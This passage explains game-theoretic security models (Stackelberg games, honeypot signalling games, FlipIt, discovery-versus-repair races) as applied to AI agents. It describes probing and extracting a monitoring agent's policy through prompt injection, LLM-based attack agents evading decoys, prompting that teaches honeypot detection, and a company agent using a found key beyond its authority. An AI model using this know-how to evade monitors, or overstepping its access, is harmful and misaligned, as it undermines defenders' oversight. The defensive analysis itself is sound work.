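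In a Stackelberg security game, the leader is a defender with a set of targets and too few resources, such as guards or monitoring capacity, to protect them all. The defender commits to a probability c(t) of covering each target t. The attacker sees these probabilities but not the day's random draw, and picks one target. Each side has two payoffs per target, one if the defender is covering it and one if not:

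defender's expected payoff at t = c(t) × Dcov(t) + (1 − c(t)) × Dunc(t)

attacker's expected payoff at t = c(t) × Acov(t) + (1 − c(t)) × Aunc(t)

Coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, so Dcov(t) is larger than Dunc(t), and Acov(t) is smaller than Aunc(t). The game does not have to be zero-sum.

The best coverage is hard to find because the attacker's choice of target depends on the coverage. The standard solution is to take each target in turn and find the coverage that gives the defender the best result if the attacker strikes there, subject to the condition that no other target would be better for the attacker. Each of these problems is a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, and computers solve such problems quickly. The defender then chooses the solution with the best result.

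The two-machine game with unequal stakes needs only two programs. As before, the company stands to lose 10 on payroll and 4 on the test server, while the attacker stands to gain 2 on payroll and 4 on the test server. Let p be the probability that the agent watches payroll.

- If the attacker is to strike the test server, the company minimises 4p subject to 2(1 − p) ≤ 4p. The condition requires p to be at least 1/3, so the smallest loss is 4/3, or 1.33.
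- If the attacker is to strike payroll, the company minimises 10(1 − p) subject to 4p ≤ 2(1 − p). Now p can be at most 1/3, and the smallest loss is 20/3, or 6.67.

The company keeps the first answer and watches payroll one third of the time, or slightly more to break the tie. At 34%, the attacker expects to gain 1.36 from the test server and 1.32 from payroll, so it attacks the test server. The company then loses 1.36 on average, compared with 2.86 in the Nash equilibrium.

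Larger games need a more compact method. Ten monitors can cover 100 machines in more than 17 trillion ways, too many to give each its own probability. In *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010) instead compute the probability that each monitor covers each machine, then use a theorem about matrices to turn those probabilities into a lottery over complete rosters. This works when each resource covers one target at a time, but it can fail when a resource covers several together. Suppose an air marshal can fly only flights 1 and 2 together or flights 2 and 3 together. Both pairs include flight 2, so no lottery over them can cover flights 1 and 3 half the time each without also covering flight 2. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr proved that with marshals of different kinds and pairs of outgoing and returning flights,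 finding the best commitment is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

### When commitment adds nothing

In a zero-sum game, the defender gains nothing by committing first, because its equilibrium strategy already minimises its worst-case loss, even if the attacker knows that strategy.

Most security games aren't zero-sum, but Korzhyk and colleagues found that a weaker version of this result still holds. It requires that the attacker strikes only one target and that any resource able to cover a group of targets can also cover any part of the group. Under these conditions, every optimal commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the defender can use it without knowing whether the attacker is watching. The defender also doesn't need to know which equilibrium the attacker has in mind, because any defender strategy from one equilibrium forms an equilibrium with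 any attacker strategy from another.

The result applies to the defender's strategy, but the payoff may still differ. The company watches payroll one third of the time under both its optimal commitment and its Nash strategy, but it loses 1.33 under the commitment and 2.86 in the Nash equilibrium. At that rate the attacker is indifferent between the two machines, and in the Nash equilibrium it strikes payroll two times in seven. If the company commits to watching payroll slightly more than a third of the time, and the attacker sees this, the attacker always strikes the test server.

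The result fails when the attacker can strike several targets at once, as attackers on computer networks often can. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one guard, three targets and two simultaneous strikes. The defender loses 11 from a strike on the first target, or 10 if it is guarded, and 3 from a strike on either of the others, or nothing if it is guarded. Guarding the first target reduces the loss there by only 1, so if the attacker cannot see the policy, the defender leaves that target unguarded in equilibrium and loses 12.5 on average. If the attacker can see the policy, the defender guards the first target two thirds of the time, which is just enough to make the attacker strike the other two, and the average loss falls to 5.

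The researchers generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings to see how often the two strategies differ. When the attacker had a single strike and targets were in groups of two or three, the optimal commitment was not part of any Nash equilibrium in fewer than 6% of games. This happened much more often when the attacker had two or three strikes. A company whose attackers can hit many machines at once therefore needs to know whether those attackers can see its policy.

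### Airports, flights and harbours

Security agencies have used these games since 2007. Police at Los Angeles International Airport used a program called ARMOR to decide where to put road checkpoints and send bomb-sniffing dogs. The Federal Air Marshal Service used a related program, IRIS, to assign marshals to flights, and the US Coast Guard adopted another, PROTECT, for harbour patrols in Boston in 2011.

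All three programs replaced schedules written by people, who are bad at being random. The airport police had tried to vary their checkpoints but never put one in the same place two days running. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning* (Jain and colleagues, 2010) simulates an attacker who could exploit that habit after watching for up to 100 days. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012) describes the same problem with patrols scheduled by people.

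Checkpoints at the airport found four drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, its first full year. But Jain and colleagues warn that the number of checkpoints also changed, and that drug offences are at best an indirect sign of protection against terrorism. They ran no controlled trial, partly because switching between old and new schedules would change what an attacker learned. In their simulations, three dog teams on an optimised schedule protected the terminals better than six teams assigned uniformly at random. But the simulated attacker responded exactly as the theory assumes, so this comparison cannot show how a real attacker would behave.

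In Boston, the Coast Guard compared its patrol records from before and after the change. A regular weekly lull disappeared, and boats visited the most valuable areas more consistently. A Coast Guard team playing terrorists also judged that deterrence had improved. At about the same time, crews received better guidance on how to patrol, which may explain some of the improvement.

Estimates in dollars are much less certain. In *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022) put the median net benefit at about $530 million for IRIS, $36 million for PROTECT and $29 million for ARMOR. These figures come from models of risk and cost, not from a count of attacks prevented. Their research centre had also funded ARMOR, according to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where researchers developed it.

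The figure for IRIS is especially hard to check. GAO (2017), the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the Transportation Security Administration had no information on how well air marshals deterred attacks, although the service cost about $800 million a year. GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2024) lists a recommendation on the effectiveness of aviation security measures as closed. But Government Executive's *TSA hasn’t assessed whether deploying air marshals to the border negatively impacts* (2024) reports that in July 2024 an inspector general still found no baseline goals for measuring the marshals' daily work. The deployments show that agencies can compute and follow randomised schedules that remove obvious patterns, but they provide little evidence on how many attacks the schedules deter.

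### What an attacker can learn about an agent

An attacker at an airport has to learn the defence by watching, but an attacker facing the company's agent can probe it by triggering harmless but suspicious activity on the payroll server and checking whether the server gets cut off. If the agent watches payroll 34% of the time, 100 independent probes will usually give an estimate within ten percentage points of that figure. About a third of the probes will also raise an alert, which could expose the attacker. The risk is lower if the attacker can buy the same agent and test it in private, although a private copy reveals only the settings that the two customers share.

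In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using security games to allocate audits of AI systems. They accept that attackers rarely see a whole policy, but argue that it is cautious to assume attackers can observe it, since a policy that holds up when partly leaked should also hold up when less of it leaks. This argument is reasonable for many security games but not for all games. In the two-by-two game above, the leader earned 0.5 from an unseen commitment to the even mixture, half of what it would have earned with no commitment.

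The individual draws have to stay secret, even if the attacker knows the probabilities. If the attacker always knows which machine the agent is watching and strikes the other one, the company loses an average of 0.34 × 4 + 0.66 × 10, or 7.96, under the 34% policy. That is worse than always watching payroll, which would lose only 4.

One reason to make the draws outside the language model is that if the model picks the machine itself, the choice is in its context, where a hostile message might extract or influence it. A separate program can draw a random number and direct the monitoring software without telling the model. An attacker who has read all the model's instructions and knows the 34% still can't tell which machine is being watched. The program also has to draw often, because if one draw lasts all week, an attacker who probes successfully on Monday will know where to strike on Tuesday.

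### Keeping to the policy

Leaders are tempted to abandon their commitments, sometimes without noticing. Under the 34% policy, a rational attacker never strikes payroll, so the defender catches nobody in the hours spent watching it. A manager who judges monitoring by the number of attacks it stops will want to move those hours to the test server. Once attackers notice the change, they will switch to payroll, where a breach does more damage.

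Software can help a defender resist this temptation, because a program will keep drawing 34% until somebody changes it. A rule written into a model's instructions is a weaker commitment, because its effect can fade within a few turns, as it did in Anthropic's reruns. Prompt injection could also make the agent abandon its policy, and a model update might change its behaviour without anyone at the company deciding to. These weaknesses favour putting the policy in the separate program that makes the draws, and recording any change to it.

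### Unknown payoffs and imperfect attackers

The defender has to know what each target is worth to the attacker in order to compute which policy to commit to, while the attacker only needs to see that policy. In a game with simultaneous moves, the attacker would also have to know the defender's payoffs, an assumption that Korzhyk and colleagues consider much harder to justify.

The company's 34% policy depends heavily on its estimate that payroll is worth 2 to the attacker. If the true value is above 2.06, the attacker strikes payroll and the expected loss rises from 1.36 to 6.60. Airport police could draw on expert formulas that estimate each terminal's value from factors such as passenger numbers. Kim and colleagues expect payoffs to be harder to estimate for language models, because the range of tasks is open-ended and they may shift quickly.

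Attackers may also fail to choose the best target even when the defender has estimated the payoffs correctly. *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) models attackers who adapt to their own past successes and failures. The Coast Guard's program uses a simpler model called quantal response, in which the attacker is more likely to strike better targets but sometimes strikes worse ones. The chance of a strike on a target is proportional to e^(λ × payoff), where λ measures how closely the attacker follows the payoffs. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response.

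This matters most when the attacker is nearly indifferent, which is exactly where the optimal commitment leaves them. With λ set to 1.5 for illustration, the attacker facing the 34% policy strikes payroll 48.5% of the time, and the expected loss is 3.90 instead of 1.36. Watching payroll more often costs a little against a perfect attacker but protects the company against both kinds of error:

| Time spent watching payroll | Loss if attacker responds as expected | Value of payroll to the attacker above which they switch to it | Loss after the switch | Loss against an imperfect attacker (λ = 1.5) | Loss if draws leak |
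|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 1.36 | 2.06 | 6.60 | 3.90 | 7.96 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 2.55 | 7.00 |
| 71% (5/7) | 2.86 | 10.00 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 5.71 |
| 100% | 4.00 | Never | – | 3.99 | 4.00 |

If the company is fairly confident about the attacker's aims, watching payroll half the time is a sensible compromise. It does 0.64 worse than the 34% policy when the attacker behaves as expected, but the attacker would switch to payroll only if it were worth twice the company's estimate. A company with no idea what its attackers want should prefer the 5/7 mix, and one that cannot keep its draws secret should watch payroll all the time.

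## Hidden moves and deception

A defender who commits openly to a policy gives the attacker information on purpose, but both sides can also gain by hiding things. An intruder who finds a file server may not know whether it is real or a decoy (also called a honeypot), a machine with no business use that exists to attract and expose intruders. Signalling games model hidden identities like this one. The company may know that somebody wants its administrator password, but not whether they stole it last week. A game called FlipIt models hidden moves like this theft.

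### Real machines and decoys

In a signalling game, one player knows its own type and sends a signal. The other player sees the signal but not the type, and then acts. Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, apply this to a network where chance makes each machine either real or a decoy. The defender knows which is which and can present any machine as either. The intruder sees only the presentation, and attacks or withdraws. The payoffs, with the defender's first, come from an earlier model by Carroll and Grosu:

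| | Intruder attacks | Intruder withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Real machine | −10, 15 | 1, 0 |
| Decoy | 5, −22 | 0, 0 |

The defender gains from an attack on a decoy because it can watch the intruder at work.

Activity is one possible signal of whether a machine is real or a decoy, since real machines are usually busy and decoys are usually idle. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) describes how a defender can make a decoy look busy by sending traffic to it or simulating mouse movements on it. The defender can also make a real machine look idle.

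If the defender presented every machine truthfully, the intruder would attack the real machines and leave the decoys alone, so the defender would do better to swap the labels. The game has no separating equilibrium, in which each type of machine sends a different signal and so reveals its type. It does have pooling equilibria, in which both types send the same signal and the intruder learns nothing from it. According to *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017), Carroll and Grosu also analysed partially separating equilibria, in which the signal shifts the intruder's belief but doesn't fully reveal the type.

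In a pooling equilibrium the intruder can rely only on the share of decoys in the network, h. An attack on a random machine pays if

15 × (1 − h) > 22 × h

or if h is below 15/37, about 40.5%. At 40% decoys the intruder attacks everything and the defender's average payoff per machine is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 10, or −4. At 41% the intruder withdraws and the defender gets 0.59. One extra decoy per hundred machines makes nearly all the difference, but Pawlick and Zhu warn against stopping right at the threshold. At 41%, attacking costs the intruder only 0.17 per machine on average, and somebody who wants to do damage may accept that.

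Signals can reveal whether a machine is real or a decoy if disguising it takes enough resources. In the table, the defender gains 5 when a decoy passes for real and 11 when a real machine passes for a decoy. If making each disguise takes more from the defender's payoff than the deception adds, the defender disguises neither kind of machine and the intruder can trust what it sees.

Intruders can also test for decoys, for example by timing instructions that run more slowly on the virtual machines often used as decoys. Suppose the defender presents every machine as real, and a test flags 80% of decoys but also 50% of real machines. Attacking a machine that passes the test is worthwhile if 15 × 0.5 × (1 − h) > 22 × 0.2 × h, so the defender now needs 63% decoys to stop all attacks. Between 30% and 63%, the intruder attacks only the machines that pass. When decoys make up between 30% and 40% of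 the network, this inaccurate test helps both sides, because the intruder would otherwise attack everything but now spares half of the real machines by mistake. Pawlick and Zhu found the same range in simulations where the defender could also vary the disguise.

*Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) treats the share of decoys as the main design choice, and *When AI Meets AI* (Li, 2026) proposes an AI agent that would decide where to put them. The share needed to stop attacks depends heavily on the assumed loss of 22 from attacking a decoy. If the loss is c, attacks stop when decoys make up 15/(15 + c) of the machines. An intruder who loses a hard-won foothold and a secret technique may well lose 22. An attacker running many disposable agents may lose only 5, so the company would need 75% decoys, or three for every real machine, which few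 companies would build. Against attackers who lose so little, decoys are probably more useful as alarms than as a deterrent.

### Control that changes hands unseen

*Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) recounts that van Dijk, Juels, Oprea and Rivest devised the game FlipIt in response to an attack on RSA Data Security, a company that made security products. Two players compete for one resource, such as an administrator account. Either can make a move to take control at any moment, and neither sees the other's moves as they happen. Each player earns money for the time in control and pays for every move. *QFlip* (2019) notes that the game's inventors applied it to managing passwords and keys.

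The simplest version is periodic play with random timing, which *BG-FlipIn* (2025) uses as its base model. Each player moves at a fixed interval but picks the time of the first move at random. Suppose the company renews the account's credentials D times a day on average and the attacker steals them A times a day. If the company moves at least as often as the attacker, a theft falls at a random point between two renewals, so the attacker keeps the account for half an interval on average, or 1/(2D) days. This gives:

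attacker's share of the time = A/(2D)

If the attacker moves more often, the same reasoning gives the company a share of D/(2A). In both cases:

company's payoff = value × company's share − cost of a renewal × D

attacker's payoff = value × attacker's share − cost of a theft × A

Suppose control of the account is worth $100 a day to either side. Renewing the credentials costs the company $100 in interrupted work, and stealing them costs the attacker $500. If the company renews every ten days, a theft gives the attacker five days of control on average, worth $500, which just covers its cost. In the Nash equilibrium, the company renews every ten days and the attacker steals the credentials every 50 days. At that rate of theft, ten days is the company's best renewal interval. The attacker holds the account 10% of the time and makes no profit. The company loses $10 a day to thefts and $10 a day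 to renewals, which leaves it $80 a day.

The attacker now uses an AI agent that makes each theft cheaper. The last column shows what the company could earn if it publicly committed to renewing just often enough to make every theft unprofitable.

| Cost of a theft | Company renews every | Attacker steals every | Attacker in control | Company's daily payoff | Daily payoff if the company commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
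| $500 | 10 days | 50 days | 10% | $80 | $90 |
| $250 | 5 days | 12.5 days | 20% | $60 | $80 |
| $100 | 2 days | 2 days | 50% | $0 | $50 |
| $50 | 4 days | 2 days | 75% | $0 | $0 |

As theft gets cheaper, the company at first renews more often. Once a theft costs less than a renewal, the company renews less often, because the attacker undoes each renewal so quickly that it is hardly worth paying for. Commitment helps at the intermediate theft costs in the table. But when a theft costs $50, the company would have to renew every day to deter the attacker, which would cost as much as the account is worth.

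The company can also use an agent to make its own moves cheaper. If a renewal costs $50 and a theft $250, the attacker's share returns to 10%, although both sides move twice as often as at the original prices. In this model, the ratio of the two costs determines each side's share of control over the account. A company whose renewals still need a phone call and a form will lose some of its share to attackers who have automated their thefts.

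These numbers hold only if the attacker cannot learn the schedule. But a stolen password stops working when the company renews it, and an attacker can work out the interval from two such failures. An attacker who then steals the new password straight after each renewal gets ten days of control instead of five for $500, so the company would have to renew every five days to deter the thefts. FlipIt also assumes that a renewal removes the attacker completely, which is often untrue after a real compromise. And it covers a single resource, unlike related games such as Cut-the-Rope, where an unseen intruder advances along a path through the network.

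Hidden moves and hidden identities often occur together. If an attacker controls a supplier's mail account 10% of the time, the company's agent should start from a 10% chance that a message from that account is hostile. *Flip the Cloud* (2015) links the game of hidden moves to the game of hidden identities in this way for a cloud service. The more the agent trusts such messages, the more the supplier's account is worth stealing, so each game affects the other.

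### Decoys against AI attackers

Several recent experiments have tested decoys against attackers built on language models, mostly using vulnerable web applications from CVE-Bench, a benchmark based on published security flaws. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested two approaches. The first placed 13 static decoys, such as misleading files and fake accounts, beside the real application. The second used a fake server where a small language model generated new files and records as the intruder explored, while ordinary software kept them consistent. Both approaches left the real application open to attack.

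Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, also prepared static decoys in advance, but added a program that detects when a visitor touches a decoy or attacks a part of the site marked as risky. The program then sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. One of the two attackers in the experiment was ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions.

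In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) separated the effect of decoys from that of ordinary repairs, using a mock database that leaked a real access key. One defence removed the leak, while the other replaced the leaked key with a fake one and blocked anyone who used it.

| Defence | Attacker | Size of test | What the attacker knew | Real targets breached: undefended → defended | Detection or delay |
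|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static decoys (Wang and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.3 | 15 applications per model, 3 tries each | No warning | 29 of 60 → 29 of 60 | – |
| Adaptive decoy (Wang and colleagues) | Same four models | Same | No warning | 29 of 60 → 0 of 60 | Decoy absorbed 50% of tool calls |
| Adaptive decoy (Wang and colleagues) | Rouxii, a decoy-hunting agent, with GPT-5.4 | 15 applications | Looks for decoys | 3 of 15 → 0 of 15 | Decoy absorbed 40% of tool calls |
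| Decoys plus isolated copy (Roh and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 applications, 1 run each | Told to distrust convenient shortcuts | 26 of 40 → 5 of 40 | – |
| Decoys plus isolated copy (Roh and colleagues) | ARTEX with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60 applications, 51 valid runs | Told to distrust convenient shortcuts | 35 of 60 → 0 of 60 | Typically caught within 5 or 6 requests, 20 to 27 seconds |
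| Fake key replacing a leak (Ghifiardi) | Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters | 20 runs | Told where to look | 20 of 20 → 0 of 20 | Caught in 19 of 20 runs |

Static decoys had no effect in one experiment and a large effect in another, most likely because only in the first could attackers return to the real application after touching a decoy. The models that Wang and colleagues tested ignored decoys unrelated to their current line of attack, or dropped them after one or two checks, and went back to the real application. In the experiment by Roh and colleagues, an attacker the program had caught could not go back. ARTEX's attacks still worked on 26 of the 60 applications, but only against copies of them.

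Roh and colleagues did not compare deception with simply blocking the same visitors, so their results do not show that deception works better. In Ghifiardi's experiment, removing the leak cut successful thefts to 0 of 20 without any decoy, so the fake key could not reduce them further. The fake key did identify the attacker, which removing the leak alone could not do. This is strong evidence for fixing known weaknesses before adding decoys, but it is little help in deciding how to handle unknown ones. The defender in the experiment by Roh and colleagues faced that problem, since it had not been told which flaw the attacker would find.

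A decoy's location also matters. In an earlier trial by Ghifiardi, a model with 9.7 billion parameters found the real key within minutes and never touched the decoys placed elsewhere on the site. There were only two such runs, but the result fits what Wang and colleagues saw in larger models.

Evidence on how much decoys delay attackers is harder to interpret. *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) reports that language-model attackers in emulated networks spent 88% to 92% of their commands on decoy machines. In the same project, layered decoys delayed attackers by 3% to 49%, depending on the attacker's strategy. Delay helps if the defender uses the time to respond, but it helps less against an attacker who can run a hundred agents at once and wait for one to avoid the decoys.

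### What may not survive better models

Warning an attacker about honeypots can greatly improve its ability to detect them. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), Rouxii correctly identified common open-source honeypots 19% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 97% of the time when the prompt listed their telltale signs. Any defence that depends on the attacker not knowing those signs is fragile, since an attacker can add them to a prompt in minutes. The traps in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), which target models' biases and limited memory, may become less effective for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues included traps of this kind among their 13 static decoys.

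Rouxii breached none of the applications protected by the adaptive decoy, although the share of the attacker's success reports that rested on fake evidence fell from 96.5% to 77.6%. The test was not very demanding, because Rouxii could breach only three of the 15 applications even without a defence.

Models' tendency to attack decoys may also change. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security firm Horizon3.ai, summarises a questionnaire study by Prinos, Brush and Denton in which 21 models made 10,962 decisions about what to attack. The models chose decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human security testers. When a model had noted in its reasoning that a target was a decoy, it still attacked it 73% of the time. The white paper concludes that decoys catch AI attackers well but do not draw them away from real targets.

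A questionnaire probably exaggerates this willingness to attack. In the signalling game, an intruder who loses nothing by attacking a decoy should attack everything, however suspicious it looks. A model answering a questionnaire also has nothing to lose. A model trained on real intrusions, where touching a decoy makes the attempt fail, might learn to be more careful. Claude Opus 4.8 seemed harder to fool in one respect. In 80 runs against the decoys of Roh and colleagues, it never submitted a planted secret as real, whereas ARTEX did so in 30 of 110 valid runs. The two attackers differed in many ways, so the model alone may not explain the gap.

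An attacker's skill may matter more than whether it suspects decoys. In the experiment by Roh and colleagues, the planning agent picked out the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans on CVE-Bench. In the other cases, the defence relied on the attacker trying something else first and touching a decoy or another watched part of the site. A stronger attacker that went straight to the flaw would give the program less to detect. The experiment also gave the attacker its own channel, so the program never had to tell visitors apart. A deployed version would have to recognise visitors by address or session, and an attacker might escape by changing its address and starting over as a new visitor.

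The attackers in these experiments were not the strongest models of late 2026. Wang and colleagues include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in their comparison of the running costs of decoys, but tested neither as an attacker. The result for fake keys is the most likely to last. If a company makes a fake key look exactly like a real one, even a very capable attacker may only be able to tell them apart by trying them, and trying the fake one sets off the alarm. The attacker can refuse to use any key it finds, but then it also gives up the real ones.

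### When the company's own agents take the bait

Decoys are supposed to give few false alarms because honest users have no reason to touch them, but AI agents weaken this assumption. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but found the fake one, used it instead and lost its access. In a later trial with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the fake key but did not use it. Two trials with small models cannot show how often this would happen in a company, but even a low rate could cause trouble.

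Suppose the company's agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day and touch a decoy in one of them on average, while a real intruder touches one every 100 days. There will be about 100 false alarms for each real one. The alarm is still useful if the response is cheap. If an intruder who goes unnoticed does $100,000 of damage, ignoring an alarm costs about $990 on average. Blocking the suspect for 15 minutes, as Ghifiardi's system did, might cost $20 in lost work, so it is worthwhile. Shutting down the order server for a day, at a cost of $50,000, is not worthwhile until somebody has checked whether the alarm is real.

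Some of these alarms would be useful even without an intruder. An agent that uses a key it found instead of its assigned one has exceeded its authority, and prompt injection may be the reason. Filtering decoys out of everything the company's own agents read would prevent false alarms, but it would also stop the decoys from catching an agent that an attacker had taken over. Giving the agents a list of decoys would be worse, because an attacker might extract it with a hostile message.

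The system that Roh and colleagues built could also mislead people. A customer mistaken for an attacker would stay on the fake copy of the site, because the system never moves anyone back, and the company would never receive any orders placed there. In their check for such mistakes, a program that followed links around the site never ended up on the copy in 117 runs. This is encouraging, but the check was easy to pass because the program did not log in, search or upload anything, which real customers would do.

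The company can limit the harm by keeping decoys out of the systems that staff and customers use for work, and by letting a person release anyone caught by mistake. Fake keys are safer than fake customer records, which an employee might copy into a report or an invoice. A few people need to know where the decoys are, but the agent that reads outside mail does not.

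## The race to find and repair weaknesses

Decoys help against an intruder who is already exploring a company's systems. The company can also find and fix the weaknesses that let intruders in, but attackers are searching for the same weaknesses, and AI agents now do much of the searching for both sides. Easier searching makes the company safer only if the company fixes weaknesses faster than attackers find them, or recovers quickly when it doesn't.

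### A race in two stages

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models this race as a Stackelberg game in which the defender commits first. The defender invests in two rates. The discovery rate, m, is how fast it finds and neutralises a weakness before anyone uses it. The repair rate, μ, is how fast it ends a compromise after a break-in. If m is 0.5 per month, the defender takes two months on average to find and neutralise a weakness. If μ is 1 per month, it takes one month on average to remove an intruder.

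The attacker sees both rates and then chooses an amount of search effort, a. Each unit of effort costs c and adds r to the rate at which the attacker finds the weakness. Both searches take a random time, with the same chance of success at every moment, so the attacker wins the race with probability

p = ra/(ra + m)

A compromise lasts 1/μ months on average and is worth v per month to the attacker, which gives

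attacker's payoff = (v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − c × a

Each further unit of effort brings in less than the one before, so an attacker for whom the first bit of effort is unprofitable will not attack at all. Starting from zero, extra effort adds vr/(mμ) to the expected gain per unit and costs c. The defender therefore deters the attack if vr/(mμ) is no larger than c, or

mμ ≥ θ, where θ = vr/c

If mμ is below θ, the attacker adds effort until the next unit costs exactly what it brings in. At that point (v/μ) × rm/(ra + m)² = c, so ra + m = √(θm/μ). Putting this into the formula for p gives

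p = 1 − √(mμ/θ)

Suppose access to the company's systems is worth $20,000 a month to an attacker. A unit of effort costs $10,000 and would find the weakness in a month on average if nobody closed it first. Then θ is 2, mμ is 0.5, and the chance of compromise is 1 − √0.25, or 50%. If an AI agent does the same search for $1,000, θ rises to 20 and the chance of compromise to about 84%. The same effort would still have given 50%, so the whole increase comes from the attacker responding to the lower price by searching more than five times as hard, while spending about half as much money.

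At the old price, the company could have deterred the attack by quadrupling either rate or doubling both. At the new price, the product of the two rates, mμ, has to be 40 times its present value. For example, the company would have to both close weaknesses in nine or ten days instead of two months and end compromises in under five days instead of a month.

Attempted attacks can increase even as security improves. If θ is 20 and the company raises m from 0.5 to 5, the chance of compromise falls from 84% to 50%, but the attacker's best response is to search almost twice as hard. A manager who saw only the number of probes might wrongly conclude that the new spending had failed.

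### When deterrence costs more than it saves

Deterring an attack may cost the company more than the attack would. Suppose each month of compromise costs the company $40,000, and each increase of 1 in its discovery rate, m, costs $15,000. At θ = 2, the company expects to lose $20,000 if it buys nothing. Raising m from 0.5 to 2 would deter the attacker but cost $22,500. The company does best to raise m only to 0.89, which costs about $5,800 and leaves the attacker a one-in-three chance of success. The expected loss is then $13,300, for a total of about $19,200.

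Majumdar and Chavan show that if the repair rate is fixed, full deterrence is the best choice only when a unit of discovery costs no more than L/(2θ), where L is the defender's loss per month of compromise. In this example, that limit is $10,000, but it falls to $1,000 when attacks cost a tenth as much. The company then has less reason to aim for deterrence, even though attacks have become more likely.

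Cheaper attacks also change which rate the company should improve. The table shows the effect of doubling each rate at θ = 20, excluding the cost of the improvement.

| Company's choice | Chance of compromise | Average length of a compromise | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rates | 84% | 1 month | $33,700 |
| Double the discovery rate | 78% | 1 month | $31,100 |
| Double the repair rate | 78% | Half a month | $15,500 |
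| Double both | 68% | Half a month | $13,700 |

Doubling the rate of either discovery or repair lowers the chance of compromise by the same amount, but faster repair also shortens any compromise that still occurs. Majumdar and Chavan found the same pattern in their own calculations. In one case where attacking took few resources, a defender who could invest in both rates had the same 58% chance of compromise as one who could invest only in discovery, but the expected time under the attacker's control was less than half as long.

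Their numbers, like the ones here, are illustrations, not estimates from real attacks. The model also assumes that an attacker earns money steadily for as long as access lasts. This fits a spy who reads the company's mail for months much better than a thief who copies the customer database in the first hour and loses little when the company repairs the system a week later. Against thieves, the company needs to spend more of its money on discovery than the table suggests.

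### Whether repair can ever finish

The race so far concerned a single weakness. Majumdar and Chavan also ask whether a defender who keeps testing and repairing can eventually close every way in. They prove, with a computer-checked proof, that the answer is yes if the list of possible attacks is finite and fixed. Testing must also have at least some minimum chance ε of finding each open attack in every round, and repairs must work and stay in place. With N possible attacks, the chance that any remain after t rounds is at most

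N × (1 − ε)^t

If the company's agent is vulnerable to 1,000 attacks and each week of testing has a 10% chance of finding any given one, the company can be 99% sure that it has found and blocked them all after 110 weeks.

Defenders can close attacks far faster when each repair stops a whole family of them instead of just one. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks and each test tries one at random. Closing them one by one takes about 7,500 tests on average. If the attacks fall into 50 families of 20, and one repair closes a whole family, about 225 tests are enough. A filter that blocks one wording of a hostile message is a slow repair, since the attacker can rephrase the message. Removing an agent's authority to revoke credentials closes every attack that depends on that authority, however the attacker words the message.

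The guarantee changes when the list of possible attacks keeps growing, as it does when an agent gets new tools or can read longer documents. Even if every attack is eventually closed, some attack may be open at every moment, and an attacker needs only one. If ten new attacks become possible each week and the company closes 10% of the open ones, the number left open settles at about 100, even though each attack lasts only about ten weeks on average.

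People disagree about which case real software resembles. *The Dual-Use Gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recounts that after Anthropic's Mythos model found many bugs in Mozilla's code, the browser maker suggested that flaws might be finite and that AI could find them all. The essay objects that this view reduces security to whether "the good model" beats "the bad model". Mozilla's hope seems reasonable for a program that hardly changes, but much less so for the company's agent, which reads free text from strangers and whose model, tools and instructions all change. An update can also undo an earlier repair. Majumdar and Chavan therefore recommend rerunning every old attack against each new version, along with harmless requests so that a filter cannot pass the test by blocking everything.

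### When attackers wear down the defence

The attacker in this model can search harder but cannot make the defender's tools work less well. Real attackers do both, for example when they test malware against security products until nothing detects it. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, builds a model around this effect. The chance of a breach is

q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a) × d × s)]

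Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side invests in AI, d is the defender's investment, a is now the attacker's investment, and s is the breadth of information the defender can draw on. As a increases, h(a) rises from 1 because AI makes attacks more potent, and δ(a) falls because the attacker learns to evade the defender's tools. Bono uses the term "adversarial discount" for the share of effectiveness that the defender loses to this evasion.

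If q₀ is 20%, s and δ are both 1, and only the defender invests, with d = 3, the chance of a breach falls to 5.9%. If the attacker's investment then doubles h, the chance rises to 11.1%. If the same investment also halves δ, it rises to 16.7%. Without any defence, the stronger attack would succeed 33.3% of the time, so the defender's investment cuts the risk by half, instead of the two thirds it would cut if δ had stayed at 1.

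To compare the two sides, Bono divides the effect of a little more attacking investment by the effect of a little more defending investment. The result is the arms race ratio, R:

R = h′(a)(1 + δds)/(hδs) + |δ′(a)|d/δ

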